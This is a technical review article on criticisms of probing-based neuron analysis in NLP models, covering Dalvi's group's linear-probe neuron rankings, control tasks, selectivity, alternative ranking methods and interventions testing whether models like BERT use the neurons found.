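# Criticisms of Probing-Based Neuron Analysis in Fahim Dalvi's Work

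## How Dalvi's group ranks neurons with a probe, and the evidence it first gave

Probing-based neuron analysis is a method for finding which units in a neural network carry information about a linguistic property, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb. Fahim Dalvi, Nadir Durrani and Hassan Sajjad developed one version of it at the Qatar Computing Research Institute (QCRI), with Yonatan Belinkov and two others at MIT. They train a simple classifier, called a probe, on the network's internal values and count the units with the largest weights in the probe as important.

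Critics object to drawing conclusions about a network from a probe's results. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) asked about probes in general whether high accuracy shows that a network encodes linguistic structure or only that the probe has learned the task. In *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, Antverg and Belinkov (2021) argued that a probe's accuracy is a poor test of a neuron ranking, and that a network may not use the information a probe can find in it. Belinkov, one of these critics, also co-authored the QCRI group's main neuron papers and was the sole author of *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a critical review of probing.

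### Neurons, activations and probes

A network that processes language represents each word as a vector, a list of numbers, and recomputes that vector layer by layer. In this literature, a neuron is one position in such a vector, and its activation is the number at that position for a given word. *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi, 2021) counts 768 neurons in the output of each layer of BERT, a language model Google released in 2018. *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models* (Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues, 2020) applies the term to any single position, even one whose value results from a long computation such as a whole transformer block, the repeated unit of models like BERT.

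Training adjusts the network until it translates or predicts words well. Nobody assigns meanings to the positions in its vectors, so whatever the 300th number in a vector comes to represent is a by-product of training.

Belinkov defines a probe with two functions. The original model *f* maps an input to an output, such as a film review to a verdict of positive or negative, and produces intermediate vectors on the way. The probe *g* maps those vectors to some other property, such as the part of speech of each word. Researchers train *f* first, then keep it fixed while *g* learns from the part-of-speech labels. If *g* then tags new sentences well, they conclude that the vectors contain information about parts of speech. Belinkov traces the practice to 2015, when researchers probed static word embeddings (one unchanging vector per word) for grammatical and semantic properties.

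Most early work scored the vector as a whole. In *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?* (2018), Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues asked which of the vector's dimensions carried the property.

### From classifier weights to a ranking

Dalvi's group named their method linguistic correlation analysis. It starts from a trained network, in their case a translation system or a language model, both built from LSTMs, a recurrent design older than the transformer. They ran sentences through the network and recorded the activations for every word. In the translation system's encoder, the half that processes the source sentence, this meant about 2,000 numbers per word. Automatic taggers supplied the part-of-speech labels. They trained the probe on 20,000 sentences and tested it on 4,000.

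On these pairs of activations and labels they trained a logistic regression classifier, minimising the loss

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_i \log P_\theta(l_i \mid x_i) + \lambda_1 \|\theta\|_1 + \lambda_2 \|\theta\|_2^2$$

$$P_\theta(l \mid x_i) = \frac{\exp(\theta_l \cdot z_i)}{\sum_{l'} \exp(\theta_{l'} \cdot z_i)}$$

Here $z_i$ is the activation vector of word $x_i$, $l_i$ is its correct label, and $\theta_l$ holds one weight per neuron for label $l$. The probe multiplies each activation by its weight, adds the products into a score for each label, and converts the scores into probabilities. The sum of logarithms shrinks as the probe assigns more probability to the correct labels. The other two terms penalise large weights, a combination called the elastic net.

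The L1 term, $\lambda_1\|\theta\|_1$, adds up the absolute values of the weights. It pushes every weight towards zero with the same force, whatever its size, so many weights end up at or near zero and a few neurons stand out. The L2 term, $\lambda_2\|\theta\|_2^2$, adds up the squares, which favours spreading weight across several neurons over concentrating it in one. For example, if two neurons have identical activations and a combined weight of 2, the L1 sum is 2 whether one neuron has all the weight or each has 1. The L2 sum is 4 in the first case and 2 in the second. Dalvi and colleagues wanted both effects because they expected a network to contain single neurons devoted to one property as well as groups of neurons that carry a property jointly.

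They set both strengths by hand to 0.00001 after trying a grid of values. This lowered accuracy on English part-of-speech tagging only from 94.0% to 93.4%. Stronger penalties lowered it much further, to below 48% at $\lambda_1 = 0.01$ and to 14.3% at 0.1, presumably because the weights had shrunk to almost nothing and the probe gave every word the same tag.

For a single label, the group ranks neurons by the absolute value of their weights. They ignore the sign because a large negative weight lowers the score for "noun" as much as a large positive one raises it. A tagging task has many labels, and the group wanted one list for the whole task. For each label, they total the absolute weights (the "weight mass") and select the top neurons that together make up a small percentage of that total. These neurons go first on the list. The group then raises the percentage step by step, adding any newly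 selected neurons to the end of the list each time.

Suppose there are three neurons and two labels, and training has produced these weights:

| Neuron | Weight for "noun" | Share of mass | Weight for "verb" | Share of mass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 | 60% | −0.5 | 10% |
| 2 | −1.0 | 10% | 2.5 | 50% |
| 3 | −3.0 | 30% | 2.0 | 40% |

At a threshold of 10%, neuron 1 is enough for "noun" and neuron 2 for "verb", so both enter the list together. The list stays the same until the threshold passes 50%, when neuron 2 is no longer enough for "verb" and neuron 3 is added. The ranking is therefore neurons 1 and 2, then neuron 3. NeuroX, the group's published toolkit, lists neurons that enter at the same step in arbitrary order, so the ranking only distinguishes between neurons added at different steps.

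Neuron 3 comes last here, although it ranks second for both labels and has a larger mean absolute weight than neuron 2 (2.5 against 1.75). Antverg and Belinkov replaced the merging procedure with a plain sort by that mean, which would give 1, 3, 2. They objected that the original gives every label the same number of neurons at each stage, regardless of how many the label needs. That does not quite match the published algorithm or the code, where labels get equal shares of weight mass and the number of neurons varies. However, the neuron with the largest absolute weight for each label does enter at the start, even if the label is rare or the probe predicts it badly.

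Another weakness of weights as a measure of importance is that a neuron with small activations needs a larger weight to move a score as far as a neuron with large activations does. Sajjad and colleagues acknowledge that the variance of neurons differs strikingly between layers, and suggest normalising the activations beforehand.

### What the group hoped to learn

Dalvi and colleagues chose a linear probe because anyone can inspect its weights. A deeper classifier mixes the neurons in its own hidden layers, so one neuron's contribution can't be read from a single number. They also cited earlier findings that non-linear probes show much the same trends as linear ones. Belinkov explained in MIT News' *Putting neural networks under the microscope* that "if this neuron is important, there should be a high weight that's learned".

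Dalvi's group mainly wanted to learn which linguistic properties are focused in a few neurons and which are distributed over many. For each label, they counted the neurons that make up the first 25% of its weight mass. In the translation models, nouns, verbs and adjectives each took several dozen. The end-of-sentence marker, adverbs like "where", and German postpositions took fewer than ten, and the months of the year only a couple. They concluded that closed classes, which have few members, are focused, while open classes are distributed. They hoped these findings would help engineers shrink models by dropping unimportant neurons, or reduce bias by finding the neurons responsible for attributes such as gender.

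These counts describe the probe's weights and depend on the penalties; a larger $\lambda_1$ would tend to lower them. The contrast between months and nouns is probably too large for the penalties to explain, but "a couple" and "several dozen" are not fixed properties of the network, unlike its number of layers.

Some of the top neurons also look convincing on inspection. In the English–French model, neuron 1960 activates most strongly on "no", "not", "nothing", "nor" and similar words, and neuron 1590 on numbers. Neuron 1925 responds most strongly to month names, though "presidential" ranks sixth.

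### Probe accuracy, masking and retraining

A probe's ranking of neurons is of little use if the probe performs its task poorly, so Dalvi and colleagues first compared the probe's accuracy with a simple baseline. The baseline gives each word its most frequent tag, ignoring context, and gives unknown words the most common tag overall. On English part-of-speech tagging, the translation model's probe scored 93.5% and the baseline 91.6%, a margin of only 1.9 points. The margin was widest on English semantic tagging, where the same model's probe scored 90.1% and the baseline 84.2%.

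The probe scored below the word-list baseline in two of the twelve comparisons. On French parts of speech, the language model's probe scored 92.4% against a baseline of 92.8%, and on French morphology, the translation model's probe scored 88.0% against 89.5%. The authors mention only the part-of-speech result and state that the probes beat the baseline in all other cases. This error does not affect the English results, but it means the translation model's neuron ranking for French morphology comes from a probe that did worse than the baseline.

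To test the ranking itself they kept only the top or bottom part of it. In the masking test, they set all other activations to zero in the test data and ran the probe as it was. In the retraining test, they trained a new probe on the selected neurons alone. For English part-of-speech tagging on the translation model, the accuracies were:

| Neurons kept | Top, masking | Bottom, masking | Top, retraining | Bottom, retraining |
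|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 69.8% | 15.8% | 89.1% | 80.6% |
| 15% | 78.3% | 17.9% | 90.5% | 84.8% |
| 20% | 84.1% | 21.5% | 91.2% | 87.2% |

With 10% of the neurons kept, the gap between top and bottom neurons is 54 points under masking and 8.5 after retraining. The gap is larger under masking because a masked probe keeps the weights it learned with all the neurons present, when each score was a sum of about 2,000 products, and most of that sum is now missing. Accuracy falls furthest with the bottom neurons because they are ranked there for having weights near zero, so their activations hardly change the scores from word to word. Their 15.8% accuracy is close to the 14.3% of the probe that heavy regularisation had flattened. A large gap under masking is therefore almost guaranteed when neurons are ranked by weight, and it is weak evidence of how much information the bottom neurons contain.

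Retraining gives those neurons new weights, and most of the accuracy returns. A neuron can have a tiny weight and still be informative, for example because another neuron correlated with it already supplied the same information. *Discovering Salient Neurons in deep NLP models* (Durrani, Dalvi and Sajjad, 2023) later confirmed on transformers that networks learn concepts redundantly, with many different subsets of neurons carrying the same information.

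The retraining result still supports the ranking, since the top neurons beat the bottom ones in every task and at every size the group tried. With 10% of the neurons, the average advantage was 12.8 points for the translation models and 25.5 for the language models. Dalvi and colleagues suspected that translation models spread information more widely, but said the difference might come from the architectures, since the translation encoder processed sentences in both directions and the language model in only one. They also concluded that a fifth of the neurons recovers most of the performance, which could help compress models. On English parts of speech, that fifth reaches 91.2%, slightly below the lookup baseline's 91.6%.

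The 2018 experiments did not include a comparison with randomly chosen neurons, so they can't show whether the top of the list is unusually good or the bottom unusually bad. Durrani and colleagues, again including Belinkov, added one in 2020. When they kept 20% of BERT's neurons and masked the rest, they got 90.2% on part-of-speech tagging with the top neurons, 28.5% with random ones and 16.9% with the bottom ones. The ranking looks much weaker on CCG supertagging, a harder task that labels each word with its syntactic role in the sentence. One of the four models, a transformer version of ELMo, scored 71.3% with the top neurons, 68.2% with random ones and 67.1% with the bottom ones. Durrani and colleagues took this as a sign that syntactic information is spread redundantly across the network.

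The same paper replaced the hand-picked penalties, which the group had found "cumbersome and error-prone", with an automatic search for the pair that maximises

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,(A_{\text{top}} - A_{\text{bottom}}) - \tfrac{1}{2}\,(A_{\text{free}} - A_{\text{pen}})$$

The first bracket is the gap in accuracy between a probe with only its top neurons unmasked and one with only its bottom neurons unmasked. The second is the accuracy lost by training the probe with the penalties being tried rather than with none. The search is more systematic than choosing penalties by eye, but it favors penalties that widen the gap between top and bottom neurons, and the masking test then uses that same gap as evidence for the ranking.

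### Ablating the probe and ablating the network

Masking is a form of ablation, the removal of neurons to see what gets worse. In the experiments above, it affects only the probe, because the zeros go into a copy of the activations after the translation system has processed the sentence. The system's translations would not change. A fall in tagging accuracy therefore shows that the probe relied on the masked neurons. To test whether the translation system itself relies on particular neurons, Dalvi and colleagues separately set neurons to zero inside it and measured the quality of its output. They mostly chose those neurons using a ranking from a different method, which compares several trained networks and uses no linguistic labels.

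The network and the probe are easy to confuse. MIT News reported that ablating high-ranking neurons in a network hurt "its performance in classifying correlated linguistic features", but the probe, not the translation network, classifies those features. In the same article, Belinkov said the result proved the neurons "important to the classification process", which is correct if that process is the probe's.

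## Does probe accuracy measure the neurons or the probe?

A probe can tag parts of speech well without finding anything about grammar in the network. To translate or predict words, the network needs different vectors for "dog" and "cat". A probe can use those differences to recognise the word, then recall the tag it usually had in the training data. The word-list baseline in Dalvi's 2018 experiments reached 91.6% on English by this kind of recall alone. Hewitt and Liang designed a test of how much a probe can memorise.

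### Control tasks

A control task keeps the sentences and vectors but replaces the labels. Each distinct word (word type) gets one tag at random, with common tags more likely than rare ones. If "dog" gets "preposition", every occurrence of "dog" has that tag, whatever the context. The tags follow no linguistic rule, so the probe must identify each word and learn its tag separately. It can only guess the tags of words missing from its training data, which limits the accuracy it can reach.

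Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. Hewitt and Liang measured it on the first layer of ELMo, a 2018 language model built from LSTMs, using 45 tags and nearly 40,000 training sentences:

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Linear, rank 10 | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
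| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

Adding a hidden layer of 1,000 units raises the probe's accuracy by 0.1 points on the real task and 21.6 points on the control task. Because this probe learns random tags almost as well as real ones, its score of 97.3% on the real task is weak evidence about ELMo. The linear probe memorises less, which supports the Dalvi group's choice of a linear classifier, but it still gives the right random tag to 71.2% of the words. The rank-10 probe compresses each vector into ten numbers before it scores the tags, which barely lowers its accuracy on the real task and makes it memorise less.

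Control tasks are still in use. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, presents selectivity as the baseline for judging a probe's accuracy. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), a probe could score well by learning how often states at each position lead to success, so the control shuffled the real labels among states at the same position. Probes trained on the unshuffled labels beat these controls in all 50 cases, on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B.

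### Selectivity with 400 neurons

In 2020, Durrani and colleagues answered the memorisation criticism with control tasks of their own. They trained one probe on all 9,984 neurons of BERT (13 layers of 768). They then took neurons from the top of their ranking, 1% at a time, until a new probe came within half a point of the first one's accuracy. For part-of-speech tagging, 400 neurons were enough. The paper gives accuracy and selectivity, and subtracting the second from the first gives the accuracy on the control task:

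| Task | Neurons | Real task | Selectivity | Implied control accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | all 9,984 | 96.04% | 14.45 | 81.59% |
| Parts of speech | top 400 | 95.86% | 31.68 | 64.18% |
| Semantic tags | all 9,984 | 92.09% | 5.77 | 86.32% |
| Semantic tags | top 400 | 92.12% | 27.17 | 64.95% |
| CCG supertags | all 9,984 | 92.16% | 7.33 | 84.83% |
| CCG supertags | top 1,500 | 92.36% | 15.06 | 77.30% |

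The procedure stops only when the smaller set of neurons and the full set have nearly equal accuracy on the real task, so almost the whole gain in selectivity comes from lower accuracy on the control task. Durrani and colleagues concluded that using all the neurons may contribute to memorisation, and that the smaller set's higher selectivity indicates the "efficacy of our neuron selection".

The figures support the conclusion about memorisation. They are much weaker evidence for the neuron selection, because a probe with fewer inputs can memorise less regardless of which neurons it uses. With 44 part-of-speech tags, the full probe has about 439,000 weights and the 400-neuron probe has 17,600. Hewitt and Liang's rank limit raised selectivity from 26.0 to 33.0 without selecting any neurons.

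Testing the selection would require training a new probe on each of several random sets of 400 neurons, for both the real task and the control task. The 2020 paper does not include this comparison. It uses random neurons only in its masking test, which does not retrain the probe or measure selectivity. Random sets of 400 would probably lower control accuracy too, but if the ranking is good, the selected neurons should stay near 96% on the real task while random sets score lower. For CCG supertags, Durrani and colleagues conceded that random neurons might achieve "a decent performance".

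In their survey, Sajjad and colleagues describe judging a selection of neurons by comparing a classifier trained on them with one trained on random neurons. They nonetheless cite the 2020 control tasks as showing that the group's probes "indeed reflect the underlying linguistic tasks". That description of the probes is fair, but it doesn't establish whether the ranking found better neurons than random selection would.

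Later work suggests that the benefit of selecting neurons depends on how many are selected. Derogar Odolou, Nazari and Salehi (2026), in *NeuroActiSep*, ranked neurons in three language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters by how well they predicted a false answer to a factual question. They then trained probes on the selected neurons and on random sets of similar size. The random sets were competitive when the sets were large, and selection helped mainly when they were very small. The study looked at false answers rather than parts of speech, so the result doesn't carry over directly to the 400 BERT neurons, but it shows why selected neurons need to be compared with random ones.

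Control accuracy also depends on the model being probed. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, found that a logistic regression probe's control accuracy on GPT-2 fell from 48.75% to 35.76% when they replaced the model's trained weights with random ones. The fall from 81.59% to 64.18% on BERT may therefore be partly because the selected neurons carry less information about word identity than the whole network does. This would support the group's selection, but separating it from the effect of size would require random sets.

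### Could memorisation distort the ranking?

A probe can use neurons that identify words to recall their tags, so these neurons may receive large weights even if they carry no information about grammar. Hewitt and Liang found a hint of this in ELMo. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on the first layer than on the second (97.2% against 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). They suggested that word identity is easier to read from the first layer because it is closer to the input. Durrani and colleagues found most of ELMo's top part-of-speech neurons in that layer.

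Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, propose measuring how many bits it would take to send someone the correct tags if that person already had the vectors. In one version, the sender transmits a small batch of tags, both sides train a probe on it, and the probe's predictions then shorten the message for the next, larger batch. If the tags follow a simple rule, the probe learns it early and the whole message is short. Random tags need a long message because the probe has to learn them word by word.

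A two-hidden-layer probe on ELMo's first layer reached 97.5% accuracy on the real task and 91.9% on the control task, but the message lengths were 96 and 515 kilobits. Message length therefore separates real structure from memorisation far more sharply than accuracy does, and Voita and Titov found it stable across probe sizes.

It also gives some support to the group's ranking. Sending the real tags took 96 kilobits from the first layer, 115 from the second and 173 from the input layer. The random tags were easiest to send from the input layer, so if word identity were all that mattered, that layer should have done best on the real tags too. Durrani and colleagues noted that the first layer's short message agreed with their results. But this agreement is about the whole layer, and the rank of an individual neuron in it could still be due to word identity.

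### Separating the probe from the ranking

Antverg and Belinkov raised a different objection. Researchers usually rank neurons with a probe, give the top neurons to the same kind of probe, and treat its accuracy as a measure of the ranking's quality. But accuracy also depends on how strong the probe is, so it can be high for badly chosen neurons or low for the best ones available. When two methods differ in both probe and ranking, their scores don't show whether the probe or the ranking made the difference.

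To separate them, Antverg and Belinkov compared three ways of ranking neurons:

- LINEAR is linguistic correlation analysis (LCA) with their plain sort by mean absolute weight, which worked better in their early experiments.
- GAUSSIAN, which Lucas Torroba Hennigen and colleagues published in 2020, assumes that each neuron's activations follow a bell curve. It starts with the single most informative neuron and repeatedly adds the one that most improves the probe's performance.
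- Probeless, their own method, doesn't train a classifier.

Probeless computes each neuron's mean activation for every label and adds up the differences between those means:

$$r_j = \sum_{z,z'} |q_j(z) - q_j(z')|$$

Here $q_j(z)$ is the mean activation of neuron $j$ over all words with label $z$. Suppose a neuron averages 1 on masculine nouns, 2 on feminine nouns and 4 on neuter nouns. The three differences are 1, 3 and 2, which add up to 6. The formula counts each pair twice, which doubles every score but doesn't change the ranking. A neuron with the same mean for all three genders scores 0. The method is fast, but it scores each neuron alone, so it can't detect groups of neurons that are informative only in combination. It also favours neurons whose activations vary over a wide range.

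They used each ranking in its normal order and in reverse, and added a random ranking, for a total of seven. They paired each of the seven with both the linear and the Gaussian probe, and trained each probe on growing sets of up to 150 neurons. They repeated this in 156 configurations, each combining a language, a grammatical attribute such as tense or gender, and one of three layers of multilingual BERT.

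In almost half of the configurations, every ranking in its normal order beat the random ranking and every reversed ranking did worse than the random one, as one would hope. In the rest, one probe using a random or reversed ranking beat the other probe using its own best ranking, at least beyond a certain number of neurons.

The Gaussian probe was more accurate in some configurations, including most of the part-of-speech ones. Antverg and Belinkov attribute this to memorisation, since the linear probe was more selective in every configuration once the sets were large enough. Part-of-speech data includes many pronouns, determiners and other function words that a probe can memorise. In other configurations, the linear probe was more accurate because the activations did not follow a bell curve. The Gaussian probe's accuracy then sometimes fell as it received more neurons, in some cases below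 the accuracy of always guessing the most common label.

This is a serious problem for comparisons between methods, but it weakens the Dalvi group's own evidence less, because that evidence compares the top, random and bottom neurons using the same type of probe. Antverg and Belinkov's significance tests also support the group's basic claim that LCA's ranking contains information about which neurons help a probe. With either probe, each ranking did better than a random one, and a random one did better than the same ranking reversed.

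With small sets of neurons, the linear probe was more accurate using the Gaussian ranking than using its own. Its own ranking gave better accuracy only with larger sets. Probeless usually gave lower accuracy than both in these tests, but Antverg and Belinkov preferred it because of a separate experiment in which they changed the neurons inside the model.

### Ranking methods as voters

Dalvi's group accepted both criticisms. Fan, Dalvi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models*, argued that a classifier's accuracy may reflect what the classifier learned, and that it favours rankings that come from similar classifiers. To demonstrate this, they trained an unregularised linear classifier on neurons from single BERT layers. For each part of speech, it had to separate words with that tag from an equal number of other words, so guessing would score about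 0.50. The average accuracies were:

| Selection | 30 neurons | 50 neurons | 70 neurons | 100 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Lasso | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Probeless | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Random | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.92 |

Lasso and Ridge are linear probes like LCA's, but Lasso uses only the L1 penalty and Ridge only the L2. With 100 random neurons out of 768, the classifier reached 0.92, four points below Probeless. Fan and colleagues read this as memorisation. It could equally mean that information about parts of speech is spread over many neurons, as the group had found before, and a control task would have helped distinguish these explanations. The evidence that accuracy favours methods similar to the probe is also mixed, since Ridge is clearly ahead but Lasso only ties with Probeless at 70 and 100 neurons.

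In place of accuracy, they proposed to measure agreement. Nobody has a list of the correct neurons for nouns, but if several different methods select the same neuron, it is more likely to be informative. Their first score, AvgOverlap, compares the top neurons of two methods by dividing the number they share by the number that appear in either set:

$$o(m_1, m_2) = \frac{|S_{m_1} \cap S_{m_2}|}{|S_{m_1} \cup S_{m_2}|}$$

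Suppose two methods each select 50 neurons and have 33 in common. Together they select 50 + 50 − 33 = 67 different neurons, so their overlap is 33/67, or 0.49. A method's AvgOverlap is its average overlap with all the other methods.

The second score, NeuronVote, also takes order into account. Each method gives points to its top neurons, with more points for higher places, and the totals produce a consensus list. A method's NeuronVote is the overlap between its own set and the consensus of the others. For parts of speech in BERT, averaged over sets of 10, 30 and 50 neurons from layers 1, 6 and 12, the scores were:

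| Method | AvgOverlap | NeuronVote |
|---|---|---|
| Probeless | 0.269 | 0.532 |
| LCA | 0.258 | 0.514 |
| Lasso | 0.240 | 0.473 |
| IoU | 0.156 | 0.365 |
| Ridge | 0.177 | 0.362 |
| Gaussian | 0.086 | 0.169 |
| Random | 0.021 | 0.021 |

IoU, like Probeless, doesn't train a classifier. It measures how much the words that strongly activate a neuron overlap with the words that have the label. LCA did well overall, but its NeuronVote fell from 0.544 in BERT's layer 6 to 0.391 in the last layer. Probeless fell only from 0.550 to 0.515, and Fan and colleagues called it the most reliable method.

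The methods' top neurons all overlap far more than chance would predict, which is good evidence that the methods respond to something in the activations. But the paper's main finding, that ranking methods share over 60% of their top neurons, applies only to some pairs. Probeless and LCA shared up to 66%, and LCA and Lasso up to 64%. Probeless and Lasso shared 55%, and Ridge never shared more than 29% with any other method. These percentages are shares of the selected neurons, so they are higher than AvgOverlap for the same sets. In the example above, a 66% share corresponds to an AvgOverlap of 0.49.

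Four of the six voters are probes, and three of those are the same linear classifier with different penalties. Fan and colleagues concede that similar methods can form a "lobby" that sways the vote, and that a method which finds entirely different neurons would score badly even if it were right. They propose adding more varied methods and checking pairs of methods for suspicious agreement. The problem arises in their own case study, which introduces MeanSelect, a method that divides the Probeless score by the range of the neuron's activations. MeanSelect scored between 0.40 and 0.48 on BERT, and they took this as a measure of confidence in the method, although one of the voters, Probeless, is almost the same method.

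Agreement among the probes can't fully explain the result, because Probeless ranked first and isn't a probe, while Ridge did poorly despite its similarity to LCA. However, Antverg and Belinkov had already found that LINEAR and Probeless tend to select the same neurons, and thought this reasonable because both methods are designed to find neurons that separate the labels. Their agreement may partly reflect this shared criterion.

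The Gaussian method is a harder case for the voting approach because it came last in the vote but gave the best ranking for small sets of neurons in Antverg and Belinkov's tests, even with a linear probe. Those tests used a different version of BERT and different labels, so the results don't strictly contradict each other. The Gaussian method may have scored low in the vote because it skips a neuron that duplicates one it has already chosen, whereas Probeless would rank both highly. If so, the low score doesn't mean that it chose worse neurons.

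Agreement also can't show that BERT uses the neurons in question. All six methods work from activations and labels, and none tests how changing a neuron affects BERT's output.

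## Does the model use the neurons that a probe finds?

A probe is trained without regard to the model's own task, such as predicting words. Belinkov considers this a main limitation of probing. High probe accuracy shows a correlation between the model's vectors and a property such as part of speech, but the model may not use that property when it makes its predictions. Information is encoded if a probe can read it from the activations, and used if it also affects the model's output.

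Belinkov's own work with Abhilasha Ravichander and Eduard Hovy shows that a probe can find information the model doesn't use. They trained models on data in which a property had the same value in every example, so learning it could not help with the task. Probes could still learn to predict the property from the models' vectors.

To find out whether a model uses a property, researchers have to change the model's vectors and see how its output changes. In 2018, Mario Giulianelli and colleagues adjusted a language model's vectors in the direction that improved a probe's predictions of singular or plural. This had little effect on the model's general performance, but it improved results on sentences designed to test subject-verb agreement. They concluded that probes can identify features a model uses. The best-known contrary evidence came in 2020.

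### Removing a property from BERT

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, removed a property from BERT's vectors and measured how much worse BERT then predicted words. They started with a linear probe, whose weights define a direction in the space of activations. To remove a direction $w$ of length 1 from a vector $h$, one subtracts the part of $h$ that lies along it:

$$h' = h - (h \cdot w)\,w$$

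For example, if $h = (2, 1)$ and $w = (0.6, 0.8)$, then $h \cdot w = 2$ and $h' = (0.8, -0.6)$. The probe's score is zero for $h'$ and for every other vector changed this way. But a new probe may find the same property along another direction. Elazar and colleagues therefore trained a new probe on the changed vectors, removed its directions too, and repeated this until a probe did little better than always guessing the most common label.

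They did this just before the layer that turns BERT's 768-number vectors into word predictions. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. BERT's accuracy was about 94% beforehand:

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy afterwards | With random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech (45 tags) | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Parts of speech (12 tags) | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
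| Named entities | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

A probe could find the start of a phrase with 85.1% accuracy, compared with 59.3% for guessing, yet BERT predicted words just as well without that information. BERT both encoded and used parts of speech. With a set of 12 tags, removing this information lowered its word-prediction accuracy by about 28 points more than removing random directions did.

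Elazar and colleagues also found almost no correlation between probe accuracy for a property and the damage from removing that property. This is weaker evidence than the comparison with random directions, because it rests on only six properties, and ranking them by damage gives the same order as ranking them by the number of directions removed.

The result for phrases also has limits. Elazar and colleagues suggested that BERT might use phrase boundaries in earlier layers but not in the last one. The input in these tests also included the word BERT had to predict. When they hid that word, as in most of BERT's training, removing information about phrase ends lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.2%, while removing random directions lowered it to 57.3%. BERT therefore seems to use this information slightly even in its last layer.

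### Zeroing neurons inside a translation system

Dalvi and colleagues ranked neurons by cross-model correlation, which involves no probe, for most of their 2018 ablations inside the translation system. They split their training data into three parts and trained a translation network on each. They scored each neuron by its highest correlation with any neuron in the other two networks, assuming that separately trained networks all learn what translation requires. They then set neurons to zero in one network and measured the fall in BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely translations match human ones.

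Zeroing the top 50 neurons, 2.5% of the total, lowered BLEU by 15 to 20 points, while zeroing the bottom 50 lowered it by only 0.5. This is strong evidence that translation depends on some neurons far more than on others, but it doesn't test LCA, the group's probe-based method.

Dalvi and colleagues tested LCA separately by zeroing neurons in the order of its rankings for English parts of speech and semantic tags. Translation quality fell less than when they zeroed the top cross-model neurons first, which they had expected because LCA ranks neurons for tagging, not translation. It fell more than when they started from the bottom of the cross-model list, but this shows little because those neurons hardly matter. The comparison did not include random neurons, so LCA's top neurons may be no more important to the translation system than average ones.

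A fall in BLEU also doesn't show which property the system lost. The system could have confused nouns with verbs or started to produce the wrong words. Sajjad and colleagues report that the top cross-model neurons mostly track a word's position in the sentence and closed classes such as punctuation and conjunctions. The ablation results suggest that these properties matter more to translation than the ones LCA was used to find.

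### Changing tense, number and gender

A more specific test is to try to change one property of the output. Bau, Belinkov and colleagues (2019), in *Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation*, did this in a study that Dalvi co-wrote. For each neuron in an English–Spanish system's encoder, they measured how well its activation on an English word predicted, say, the tense of the matching Spanish word. They then set the best neurons to a new value before the system produced its translation:

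$$\alpha = \mu_1 + \beta(\mu_1 - \mu_2)$$

Here $\mu_1$ is the neuron's mean activation for the current tense and $\mu_2$ is its mean for the desired one. Suppose the change is from past to present, and the means are 0.4 for past and −0.2 for present. With $\beta = -1$, the neuron takes the present-tense mean of −0.2, and with $\beta = -2$ it overshoots to −0.8.

Bau and colleagues changed past tense to present in at most 67% of cases, which lowered the BLEU score by about 2 points. The best success rates were 37% for number and 21% for gender, each with five neurons, and changing more neurons did not help. They suspected that the network spreads number and gender over more neurons than it does tense.

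These results are much better evidence than a fall in BLEU that the model uses the neurons, at least for tense. However, Bau and colleagues ranked the neurons with a separate small classifier for each one, rather than with LCA, so the experiment shows that some neurons control tense but not that LCA would find them.

Their definition of success was also lenient, because the matching Spanish word had to have the desired tense, number or gender but didn't have to be the right word. In one of their examples, a small change to a number neuron turned "Las partes interesadas" (the interested parties) into the singular "La parte interesada". A larger change produced "Gran útil", which is singular but meaningless.

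Some changes were also extreme. To get the present tense in one example, they set a neuron to −20 in the English–French system and to −50 in the English–Chinese one. An LSTM's outputs normally lie between −1 and 1, so the rest of the network never receives such values in ordinary use.

### Shifting neurons in BERT

Antverg and Belinkov applied this kind of test to neuron rankings, including LCA's. The second pitfall they describe is that earlier studies judged rankings by the information neurons encode, without checking whether the model uses it. They changed the top neurons of each ranking in multilingual BERT, ran the remaining layers, and looked at the word BERT predicted.

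Their main intervention shifts a word's activations from one label towards another. They call it "translation" in the geometric sense, which has nothing to do with translating between languages. To move a word from label $z$ to label $z'$, they change each selected neuron $j$ as follows:

$$h_j \leftarrow h_j + \alpha_j\,\big(q_j(z') - q_j(z)\big)$$

As before, $q_j(z)$ is the neuron's mean activation for a label. The coefficient $\alpha_j$ is largest for the top-ranked neuron and decreases for lower-ranked ones. Antverg and Belinkov tried maximum values from 1 to 12 and chose 8. If a neuron averages 1 on masculine words and 2 on feminine ones, a coefficient of 8 would change its activation on a masculine word from 1.3 to 9.3.

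They counted how often BERT predicted the correct lemma (the dictionary form) but the wrong value for the property. For tense, changing "makes" to "made" counts, but changing it to "prepared" does not. This score is stricter than Bau and colleagues' success rate because the lemma must stay the same.

For Spanish gender in layer 2, shifting the 50 neurons that Probeless ranked highest produced such changes in 37% of predictions. The total error rate was 49%, so another 12% of predictions went wrong in some other way. Zeroing 50 neurons from the same ranking produced no such changes, and the error rate was only 1%.

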